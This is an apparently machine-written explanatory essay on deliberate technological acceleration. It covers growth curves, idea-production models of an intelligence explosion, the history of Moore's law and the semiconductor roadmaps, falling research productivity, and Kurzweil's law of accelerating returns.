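# Deliberate technological acceleration and its role in visions of the singularity

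## What accelerating change means, and how it became something to steer

Deliberate technological acceleration is the effort to make technology advance faster than it otherwise would. People have tried it through industry roadmaps, government research programmes, political movements and, most recently, AI systems that do AI research. Many of them have aimed for the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast or too profound for people to follow or control. Most of these efforts draw on the older idea of accelerating change, the claim that the rate of technological change rises over time.

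Writers on the subject often conflate three claims: that technology has sped up, that it will keep speeding up, and that people should make it speed up. The first is historical and depends on records of output, power or computation, and on the choice of what to measure. The second is a forecast, which needs those records plus a reason to think that the causes of past acceleration will continue. The third is a recommendation, which needs grounds for believing that faster is better and that effort can change the pace, which trend curves do not provide. A person can accept the historical claim and reject the other two, or can consistently believe that progress is slowing and that people should push harder for that reason.

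The forecast that technology will accelerate is in tension with the recommendation to accelerate it, because if acceleration followed something like a physical law, it would need no help. The tension is weaker if the regularity arises from human effort, as a city's growth arises from thousands of separate decisions to move there. But that kind of regularity lasts only as long as people keep pushing, and they could push less or direct their effort elsewhere. Any attempt at deliberate acceleration therefore raises the factual question of whether the effort changed the pace or the same curve would have appeared without it.

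### Five ways to grow

Writers disagree about what is accelerating. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a survey for policy makers, lists candidates including intelligence, computations per second for a fixed number of dollars, the growth rate of the economy, and the density of energy flow through physical systems. One of these can increase quickly while another increases slowly. Writers also use "acceleration" to describe curves of quite different shapes.

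| Curve | Rule | Step 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Exponential | double | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Double-exponential | square the last value | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | 18 billion billion |
| Hyperbolic | divide 60 by the steps left until step 6 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 | infinite |
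| S-curve | nearly double, under a ceiling of 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 31 | 60 |

Linear growth does not accelerate. Exponential growth accelerates when measured by the amount added at each step, which rises, but not when measured by the percentage added, which stays the same. In double-exponential growth, the percentage rises too.

For a while, the hyperbolic series looks the slowest of the accelerating ones. It has grown only sixfold after five steps, but at the sixth it has no finite value. This is because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The series goes from 10 to 20 in three steps, from 20 to 40 in one and a half, and from 40 to 80 in three quarters of a step. Because 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on adds up to 6, infinitely many doublings fit in before step 6. An exponential takes the same time for every doubling, so infinitely many doublings would need infinitely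 many steps. The double-exponential doubles faster and faster (31 doublings by step 5, 63 by step 6), but the count is still finite at any given step. None of the other four curves fits infinitely many doublings into a finite number of steps, however steep it looks on a chart.

The S-curve is the awkward one for forecasters. At step 5 it stands at 31 where pure doubling gives 32, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. At step 10 it stands at 506 where doubling gives 1,024, and at step 14 it has almost stopped, at 942. The brake on an S-curve is proportional to the share of the ceiling already used up, and at 16 out of 1,000 that share is under 2%. Early data therefore carry almost no information about how high the ceiling is, or whether there is one. A beautiful exponential fit to the past is weaker evidence about the future than it looks. (Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns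 includes an answer to this, in which new technologies take over as old ones level off.)

### An equation for ideas

Economists who study growth have a compact way of asking which curve technology should follow. They write

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

where A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises with time t. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that converts their work into ideas. The exponent λ measures what extra researchers add. At λ = 1, twice as many people find ideas twice as fast; at λ = 3/4 they find them only about 1.7 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures what the existing stock does to the search for the next idea. If φ is positive, old ideas help. If it is negative, the easy ideas have gone and each new one costs more.

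If the number of researchers stays constant, the growth of knowledge depends on φ. When φ is below 1, the stock of knowledge grows in the long run like t raised to the power 1/(1 − φ), as *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) shows for a closely related model. That gives a straight line when φ is 0 and the square of time when φ is 1/2. Technology keeps advancing, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. When φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When φ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and the stock of knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) traces the case φ = 1 to the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, and the case between 0 and 1 to Charles Jones's 1995 model.

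In Romer's model, a government that doubles the number of researchers raises the growth rate for good, whereas in Jones's model it permanently raises the level of technology but speeds up growth only temporarily. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) makes the same distinction between growth rates and levels in a newer model of Jones's type, where population growth ultimately drives long-run growth, while saving and research intensity mainly set levels. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the long-run growth rate as the degree of increasing returns times the growth rate of research effort. In the symbols above, technology grows in the long run at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of L.

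*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives estimates for the whole economy. It takes λ as 3/4 and β, which equals 1 − φ, as 2.4, so φ is −1.4. It takes research effort to have grown by about 4% a year since 1930. Together these figures imply technological growth of 1.25% a year. To double that rate permanently, research effort would have to grow by 8% a year, doubling every nine years, which human populations cannot sustain. In a 2021 working paper, an earlier version of the same review, Jones warns that American growth could slow markedly, because for more than fifty years it has drawn on rising education and research intensity. Jones also sees two opposing forces: talented people whom science has so far missed, and the longer-term prospect that AI could assist researchers or replace them.

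Replacing them changes the mathematics. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lets A stand for the efficiency of AI software and C for the computing power available to run AI researchers, so that L = CA. Better software now means more researchers. Put that into the equation and it becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(λ + φ)

With C held fixed, growth reaches infinity at a finite date whenever λ + φ exceeds 1, a much weaker condition than φ > 1. Suppose φ = 1/2, λ = 3/4, and the starting level and the constants are 1. With a fixed number of researchers, A runs 1, 2.25, 4, 6.25, 9 over four units of time. If A supplies the researchers instead, and ideas are just as hard to find, it runs 1, 3.2, 16, 256 and becomes infinite at the fourth unit.

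That infinity should not be taken literally. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that researchers who apply the equation to AI treat it as the point where the model breaks down. The paper also recalls an old hyperbolic forecast for world population. When the paper appeared in October 2026, the forecast's date was a month away and the population was still finite. It is also unclear whether the condition holds. With the economy-wide numbers, λ + φ is −0.65, far below 1. Software may be an easier field than the economy at large, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges the evidence on that inconclusive, while treating hyperbolic growth in software as plausible enough to prepare for.

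Technology could still accelerate greatly without its growth becoming infinite. Using the same unpromising values, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that a fast-growing supply of AI researchers could raise the level of technology about fiftyfold in a decade, an increase that would take more than 300 years at the ordinary pace. Nearly all of that result comes from the assumed growth in AI research effort, so that assumption deserves the most scrutiny.

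### From coal output to competition

In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter dated 1904 in his autobiography, the American historian Henry Adams estimated that world coal output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against steamships. A passenger in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a ship with 30,000 horsepower, and halving that every decade gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He had no figures for the eighteenth century, so he proposed a doubling time of fifty years, or perhaps twenty-five, and remarked that the period hardly mattered until people admitted the acceleration itself. A steady ten-year doubling is ordinary exponential growth, so the stronger idea, that the doubling time had itself been shrinking, depended on his guess about the eighteenth century.

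Adams was sure that the law would not slacken "to suit the convenience of man", but he was wary of helping it along. He wrote that the teacher of 1900 might stimulate the new forces if foolhardy, resist them if foolish, or balance them if intelligent.

Five years later Adams tried to calculate when the curve would end. His essay on the "rule of phase", which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, divides history into phases of thought, each lasting the square root of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years gives way to a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about seventeen and a half years follows, then an "ethereal" one of about four, which brings thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, the limit would move to about 2025. These results depend on the unit of time, because 300 years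 is 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years instead of seventeen. Adams offered the rule as an experiment and left open what the limit would mean, suggesting it might be a long stationary period or human control of cosmic forces.

Half a century on, the mathematician John von Neumann worried about acceleration for a more concrete reason. Faster technology, wrote von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, had mostly not shortened the time that large operations took, because human reactions and habits set that time. It had enlarged the area they covered. By the 1950s they covered the globe, so further acceleration had no more room to spread into. He saw no remedy in suppressing the most dangerous inventions one by one, since technologies intertwine so closely that only an end to all technological progress would do it. ["For progress there is no cure,"](von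 Neumann)

 he concluded.

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Eden finds three elements in careful accounts of the singularity: acceleration, a break in history, and intelligence far above the human level. Ulam's one-sentence remark contains the first two but doesn't mention thinking machines.

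The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied both the missing element and a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". This describes the step from L to CA in words, seven years after Ulam's obituary, though Good had no exponents and assumed that each round of improvement would make the next one possible. He began the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Adams had called stimulation foolhardy, but Good thought the danger lay in delay. He added one proviso, that the machine be docile enough to tell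 people how to keep it under control.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its modern form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. His argument relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that the singularity might fail to arrive if people could not automate the design work needed to sustain this improvement, in which case hardware progress would level off in an S-curve.

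Vinge's new argument was that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it, because each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a history of these predictions, identifies competition as the driver Vinge had added since his first article on the subject in 1983. Competition could explain how acceleration can be dependable and still need people's help, since rivals keep accelerating on purpose, each for fear of the others. But the argument then depends on how governments and firms behave, so the history of technologies that people have slowed can count against it. Fisher and Severini also point out that belief in a transforming technology strengthens the race, because anyone who expects it has a reason to want it first.

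Vinge argued that nobody could stop the singularity, but he thought people could still choose some of its initial conditions. "We are the initiators," he wrote, noting that even a large avalanche starts from something small. He favoured reaching the singularity by amplifying human intelligence, which he thought was probably easier than building a mind from nothing. He proposed entering teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments, developing better tools for group work, and treating the internet as a combined human and machine instrument.

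## Moore's law as a forecast the chip industry organised itself to meet

Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware, commonly known as Moore's law, in which the number of transistors, or electronic switches, on a chip doubles about every two years. Few industries have planned around an exponential trend so openly or for so long. If planning can keep a technology on such a trend, or speed it up, the effect should be visible in the chip industry.

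### Cost, defects and doubling

Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker, when he made the forecast, which he based on manufacturing costs. A simple chip cost nearly the same to make however many components it carried, so adding components lowered the cost of each one. But each added component also raised the chance of a defect that could ruin the whole chip. The cost per component was therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put that number at 50, observed that it had roughly doubled every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

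In a simple model, every component has the same small chance p of ruining the chip, so a chip with N components works with a probability of about e^(−pN). If each attempt costs C, the cost per component on a working chip is C e^(pN) / N, which is lowest when N = 1/p. An optimum of fifty components corresponds to a p of 2%. Halving p doubles the optimal number of components and halves the cost of each. In this model, Moore was forecasting that engineers would halve p every year for a decade, which he thought they could do without any fundamental research.

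Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, which he had co-founded, broke the growth down into its causes. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) estimated that the area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold since 1959, and that finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these account for a 640-fold increase in components per chip, but doubling every year would have produced an increase of about 65,000-fold. He credited the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which largely meant using space that earlier designs had wasted. The space still wasted was enough for perhaps another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. His figures roughly support this, since larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled the count every 1.7 years.

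Moore's 1965 forecast was slightly too high. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the ten years. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi points out that Moore's chart showed the 1975 chip at about 32,000 components, while his calculations assumed 64,000. The lower figure matches nine doublings from the 64 or so components implied by the original forecast. That chip was a new kind of memory, which Intel soon dropped because natural background radiation disturbed it, so the slowdown Moore had expected by 1980 came almost at once. The popular doubling time of 18 months appears in neither of his papers.

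### How a roadmap works

In 1975 the law was still mostly a description, and Moore later doubted that anyone had been planning a business around it. Competition from Japan changed that. The Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint research programme on chip manufacturing from 1976 to 1979. Japanese firms then brought the 64-kilobit memory chip to market almost two years before most of their American rivals, which had lost time on experimental methods. Earlier, such a delay might have postponed the whole generation of chips, but this time the late firms lost the market.

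The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, concluded that research needed a common direction, and sponsored a first roadmap in 1992. National editions followed in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 the association invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the resulting international roadmap was fully revised every other year.

Kyu, in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, uses the published editions to reconstruct the procedure, which begins with a target and a date. The 1994 edition called for memory chips to hold four times as many bits every three years, or double every 18 months. Its table gave each generation a year and a minimum feature size, the width of the smallest structures on the chip: 0.35 micrometres in 1995, 0.25 in 1998, 0.18 in 2001, and so on down to 0.07 in 2010. Each step multiplies the width by about 0.7, which roughly halves the area of a component,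 so twice as many fit. Larger chips and better layouts had to supply the other factor of two. The table also projected that the cost of a transistor in a microprocessor would fall from a thousandth of a cent to a fiftieth of that by 2010.

Engineers could work out many of the other requirements from the feature size. Robert Dennard and his colleagues had shown in 1974 that if a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink by the same factor, the circuit gets faster in proportion while the power it uses per unit of area stays the same. A feature size for 2004 therefore implied a voltage and a speed for that year. Eight working groups of specialists turned the main figures into requirements for their own fields, including lithography (printing patterns onto silicon), wiring, packaging and factory design.

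The tables gave each requirement a colour for every year. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew how to meet the requirement. Engineers called the red region the "redbrick wall". The tables covered the next 15 years, or five generations, which was long enough to include requirements with no known solution. Companies were to pay for research on the nearest two generations themselves, universities, government laboratories and consortia would lead on the most distant one, and everyone would share the research in between. A maker of lithography machines could start on a tool for chips that no customer had yet designed, with some confidence that materials suppliers were aiming at the same year.

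The roadmaps did not specify how to meet a target or who should pay for a given project. Kyu stresses that they were guides, which companies did not have to follow.

### Late cells and early processors

The table below uses Kyu's figures to compare targets for the area of one DRAM cell with what followed. DRAM is a computer's ordinary working memory. The comparison assumes that an edition's entry for its own year is a fair guide to actual production.

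| Year | Target in the 2001 edition (square micrometres) | Entry in that year's own edition | Excess over target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.060 | 0.082 | 37% |
| 2005 | 0.038 | 0.0514 | 35% |
| 2007 | 0.025 | 0.0277 | 11% |
| 2013 | 0.0041 | 0.0047 | 15% |

In 2001 the chip industry had no known manufacturable way to meet its target for 2013. By 2013 it had shrunk the cell about 29-fold and come within 15% of the target. Kyu credits a radical change in transistor structure, which researchers had started working on early because they knew that shrinking alone would not be enough.

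Processors did better than their schedule. The 1994 edition had 0.18 micrometres down for 2001 and 0.13 for 2004, but microprocessors reached those sizes in October 1999 and July 2001. A feature size of 0.07 was due in 2010, and processors at 0.065 appeared in January 2006. (Process names are only a rough guide to actual dimensions, but a gap of four years is hard to put down to naming.)

Moore explains the acceleration in Kevin Kelly's essay *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, published on The Technium. He recalls that once the industry recognised its three-year cycle, "we" moved to two years to get ahead of the competition, and says, "We changed the slope." This is about as clear a case of deliberate acceleration as the history of chips offers. It happened because a published pace gave rivals something to beat, so the industry moved faster than the forecast instead of merely fulfilling it.

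### Belief, agreement, salesmanship or physics

Moore came to call his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". He said in 1996 that everyone in the industry recognised that a firm would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. Carver Mead, the engineer who named the law, attributed it to people putting energy into what they believe is possible. On this account, the forecast comes true because companies base their production plans on it.

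The historian David Brock prefers to compare Moore's law to an act of Congress, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* The steps in chip making depend on each other, so changing one requires changes to those before and after it, often at other companies whose laboratories are closed to outsiders. A common target lets these companies prepare without knowing exactly what the others are doing. This explanation differs slightly from the appeal to belief, because an engineer could privately doubt that the next generation was feasible and still work to the target date because suppliers and competitors were doing so.

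*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history, treats Moore's law as a tool that Moore designed for managing research, selling Fairchild's and Intel's chips and beating other firms. Intel could not keep up with the law's pace unless other companies developed the materials and machines, so Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry and established the roadmaps to set its direction and pace. This account fits the roadmap years well, but it fits 1975 less well if Moore was right that hardly anyone was paying attention then. However, his recollection of his own influence decades later is not the best evidence.

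Kelly thinks this account reverses cause and effect. He argues that the exponential comes from the physics of small things, because shrinking a circuit makes it faster and cheaper and lets it use less power. His best evidence is that the density of magnetic disks began to grow exponentially in 1956, long before anyone formulated a law about it, and Kurzweil has traced a similar curve for computing back to 1900. Chips, too, were on their curve before Moore published, so the forecast cannot have started the trend. Kelly adds that investors would have loved a Moore's law for batteries and solar panels, but their wanting one did not produce it. Solar panels have become far cheaper since he made that comparison in about 2009, which weakens it.

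Tuomi denies that there is a regularity to explain. He plotted Intel's processors and found that their transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. He also shows how much such a chart depends on its maker's choices. The 16-kilobit memory chip can be dated to 1976, when it became available, or to around 1983, when shipments peaked. When Intel began putting memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor, the transistor count jumped, partly because it now included the memory.

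This is a good argument against the 18-month version and against the idea that growth was smooth, but a weaker one against the two-year version. Tuomi's first processor, from 1971, has 2,250 transistors and his last, from 2000, has 42 million, which works out at a doubling every 24 and a half months. The rate varied a good deal along the way, but by 2000 the count was very close to what doubling every two years would have produced.

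The trend began before people believed in it. The disk industry offers better evidence than the chip industry on whether people can change the rate of such a trend. According to The Technium, IBM improved the density of its disks by about 25% a year from 1956 to 1991, a pace that its patents and profit margins made comfortable. Then smaller competitors began improving faster. IBM ordered a rise to 60% a year, its rivals responded, and by the late 1990s the rate exceeded 100%, although the physics of magnetism had not changed. Kelly accepts this and concludes that nature fixes the exponential shape while economics fixes the slope. That concession matters more than the rest of the essay to anyone who wants to speed technology up or slow it down, because they want to change the slope.

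The contribution of the roadmaps themselves is harder to measure. Memory density doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, mostly before there was a roadmap. Between 2001 and 2017, by Kyu's figures, the area of a DRAM cell halved about every 34 months, so memory scaling did not accelerate under the international roadmap. It may have slowed even more without one, but there was no chip industry without a roadmap to compare it with.

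### Eighteen times the effort

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The effort was therefore far from constant, whereas Kelly had imagined that even Soviet planners would have seen chips improve exponentially "as constant linear effort is applied".

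The working-paper version, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), sets out the method. It rests on an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is growth of 35% a year with continuous compounding. It estimates the number of researchers from the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip equipment, using patents to judge how much of a conglomerate's research concerned chips. It divides this spending by the average income of college-educated men to get the number of skilled people the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed constant, so research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, must have fallen 18-fold.

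Spread over 43 years, this is a fall of about 6.8% a year. A quantity shrinking at that rate halves in a little over ten years (ln 2 / 0.068). To keep density doubling every two years, the industry therefore had to double its research effort about every ten years. It did so 4.2 times between 1971 and 2014, which multiplied the effort by about 18 (2^4.2). If the same trend had continued to 2026, keeping that pace would take about 40 times the effort of 1971.

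The weakest point is that the growth rate is an assumption. But any slowdown in Moore's law would make the fall in productivity larger, so the assumption probably understates the fall. Missing research from the early years would be more damaging, because it would exaggerate the rise in research effort. Bloom and colleagues tried to guard against this by including forgotten firms as well as famous ones. Their other ways of counting the industry's research give falls of between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold fall, but this is a poor guide to the industry because Intel did only 0.4% of its research in 1971.

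This result rules out the idea that chips would have improved at the same rate whatever people did. It also makes the straight line puzzling, because research budgets had to grow at about the right speed, decade after decade, to cancel out the falling productivity. A shared target could explain that growth, since firms committed to the next generation of chips will spend what it requires. Bloom and colleagues instead suggest demand as the explanation, because chips are useful in so much of the economy that the extra research stayed worth paying for. Probably both were at work, though no roadmap could have paid for itself without the demand.

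Chips are not a special case. The same method gives falling research productivity nearly everywhere the economists looked.

| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 11 |
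| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | none (rising) |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Years of life saved from heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 |
| Sales growth of US listed companies | three decades | −11.1% | 6 |

These measures vary in quality. Sales can grow for reasons unrelated to ideas, and a count of new drugs gives minor and major ones equal weight. The decline is not always steady either. Research productivity for cancer rose until the mid-1980s before it fell. Across the whole economy, research productivity has fallen about 41-fold since the 1930s, which suggests that new fields have not made up for the decline in older ones.

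### Is a constant percentage the right yardstick?

The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, found this framing odd when responding to an earlier draft, which put the rise in effort at 25-fold. By his count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips some 32 million times denser. He asked, in effect, why anyone would expect the step from 32 million to 64 million to take no more people than the step from one to two. Exponential growth is not the natural default just because exponential models are easy to write down.

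The finding does reverse if research productivity is measured by the density added each year. At the growth rate that Bloom and colleagues use, density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the density added each year rose by the same factor. The number of researchers rose only 18-fold, so by this measure each researcher became more than 160,000 times as productive. The claim that "ideas are getting harder to find" therefore does not mean that each engineer was adding less density than before.

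Bloom and colleagues come close to granting this when they remark that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They estimate that each doubling of chip density raises the research needed for the next one by only about 15%, whereas a doubling of the level of technology in the economy as a whole raises it about tenfold. (In the equation for ideas, φ is about 0.8 for chips and well below zero for the economy.) The research effort behind chips grew so much because the doublings came so quickly, and the 15% increases compounded over 21 of them.

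DeLong is right about the word "harder", and right that an exponential needs a justification like any other curve. But his objection does not change the arithmetic. The roadmaps set targets for percentage growth, and forecasts of a singularity extend percentage growth into the future, so that is the relevant measure for both. However impressive the last doubling was, keeping the next one on schedule requires extra researchers.

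### After the international roadmap

The international series ended with its 2015 edition. Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, had a revised agenda and published its first report in 2017. Two developments had made a common density target less useful, though Kyu does not single out a cause for the change. The cost of a new chip factory had doubled about every four years, reaching $14 billion by 2015, and many firms could no longer afford to keep up. Customers had also begun to want different things. From 2005 the roadmap distinguished "More Moore", meaning further shrinking and its equivalents, from "More than Moore", meaning functions such as sensing and wireless communication that do not necessarily improve with shrinking.

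The wall had also come closer. For DRAM cells, it was 12 years away in the 2001 edition and four years away in the 2017 edition. The target area of a cell halved about every two and a half years in the 2001 edition, and about every four years in the 2017 edition. The 2017 edition set targets of 0.00078 square micrometres for 2024 and 0.00048 for 2027. The 2011 edition's target for 2026 was 0.00014, less than a third of the 2027 target in the newer edition.

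If transistors shrink more slowly, growth in computing power need not slow in proportion. The Technium lists other ways to increase computing power, including larger chips, transistors stacked in layers, specialised accelerators and many chips working in parallel. Kelly expects one of these to provide the next growth curve and engineers to adopt that curve as a target as soon as somebody plots it.

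## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the case against it

Kelly hopes that a new growth curve will take over from shrinking transistors. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built and sold machines that read print and recognised speech, makes the bolder claim that a new curve always takes over and that each one climbs more steeply than the last. He named this the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and based two later books on it, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) sets out the argument briefly, with a mathematical model and a list of predicted dates, some of which have now passed.

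### Tools, money and successors

Kurzweil treats technology as an evolutionary process that continues biological evolution. He argues that such a process speeds up because each stage uses the methods developed in the previous one. For example, engineers designed the first computers on paper, but now use computers to design new ones.

Spending creates a second feedback loop. As computing gets cheaper, people spend more on it, which funds further improvement. Kurzweil argues that this makes the growth rate itself increase.

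His third claim is that exponential growth continues even though every paradigm, or way of solving a problem, reaches a limit. Shrinking transistors on a flat chip is one such paradigm, and Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019. Progress within each paradigm follows an S-curve, but a new paradigm takes over when the old one levels off, and the successive S-curves add up to a continuing exponential. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* explains why a successor tends to be ready in time. When a paradigm matures, research money moves to the alternatives, which usually already have a niche market. Around 1960, for example, engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and maintain the vacuum, but manufacturers were already selling transistors in portable radios.

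This explains one handover well, but it doesn't show that every technology will have a successor already developing in a niche. In crewed spaceflight, for example, nothing comparable followed the Moon landings. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, complains more generally that Kurzweil picked technologies that fit the law and left out the many that break it. Kurzweil responds to the objection about limits by arguing that an evolutionary process doesn't run out of resources as rabbits run out of grass, because it draws on its own accumulated order and on the variety of its surroundings. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but thinks that limit is a couple of centuries away.

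### The assumption behind the double exponential

The model has three variables to begin with. V is the power of computing per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power:

V = C₁W and W = C₂ ∫ V dt

Together these give dW/dt = C₁C₂W. Knowledge grows at a constant percentage rate, so both W and V rise exponentially. This is the φ = 1 case of the economists' equation for ideas, with computers in place of researchers.

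To get from there to double-exponential growth, Kurzweil adds N, the amount that people spend on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially at some rate g. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V, so

dW/dt = C₁C₂ e^(gt) W, which gives W = W₀ exp[(C₁C₂/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

That is an exponential inside an exponential. (The solution in Kurzweil's essay is slightly different. He writes V = Ca(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), which is Cb raised to a multiple of t², and the growth rate of such a curve rises only in a straight line. The slip is in the algebra, since his assumptions do produce a double exponential.)

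Kurzweil calls the proportionality between power and knowledge conservative, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them. But his result holds only if the proportionality is exact. Suppose knowledge accumulates in proportion to N times V^θ, where θ = 1 gives Kurzweil's curve. If θ is a little below 1, because each further discovery is a little harder, growth settles into an ordinary exponential at 1/(1 − θ) times the growth rate of spending. If θ is above 1, the model reaches infinity at a finite date.

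| Assumption | Step 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant spending, θ = 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Spending doubles each step, θ = 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 20 | 1,097 | 3.3 million |
| Spending doubles each step, θ = 0.8 | 1 | 2.5 | 10 | 80 | 1,024 |

The value 0.8 is roughly what Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for chips, although their exponent describes human researchers. It still allows very fast growth, in the long run five times as fast as the growth in spending. But the growth rate stops rising, and growth depends entirely on people continuing to spend more.

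### Forty-nine machines

The evidence for the law comes mainly from computing. Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century by the speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. On a logarithmic scale, where an exponential is a straight line, the points bent upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He fitted a formula to the data:

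calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^[6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11]

This formula gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000, and under 11 months in 2026.

The machines ran on five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil used this history to answer Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who had described Moore's law as "a set of industry expectations and goals". If the trend goes back to the tabulating machines of the 1890 census, an agreement among chip makers could not have started it. Kurzweil saw Moore's law as one part of a more fundamental pattern.

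That settles where the trend began, but the chip industry's roadmaps could still have affected its pace. Kurzweil's data make this more likely, because the slope changed twice in a century, and in his model a rising slope comes from N, which reflects people's decisions about spending. Machines also become famous partly by being fast for their price, so a sample of 49 famous machines will show the best performance for the price that manufacturers were selling.

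### Twenty thousand years in a century

The essay's best-known claim is that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil reaches this figure by assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The total depends on how one counts the years within each decade.

| Quantity, in years of progress at the rate of 2000 | Each decade at its closing rate | Continuous growth |
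|---|---|---|
| Progress from 2000 to 2100 | 20,460 | 14,760 |
| Progress from 1900 to 2000 | 20 | 14 |
| Ratio of the two centuries | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Calendar years needed for the next 100 years of progress | 25 | 30 |

Kurzweil's figures of 20,000 and 25 match the first column. That method applies to the whole first decade a speed that technology reaches only at the end of it, so it overstates the total by more than a third. Even without this error, his claim that the century would see almost a thousand times as much change as the last one holds, because ten doublings multiply any quantity by 1,024. He also says that the acceleration is itself accelerating, which would make both columns too low.

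The weak point in Kurzweil's law is that a "year of progress" has no definition, unlike computing speed per dollar. Kurzweil supports his claim that the rate of progress doubles every ten years with examples of how quickly societies took up the printing press, the mobile phone and the web. In his 2005 book, he says the twentieth century's achievements would take 20 years at the pace of 2000, and that the same amount of progress would then take 14 years, then seven. The historian Michael Bess discusses this version in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* and objects that no real process can keep accelerating this way.

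### Where is the ceiling?

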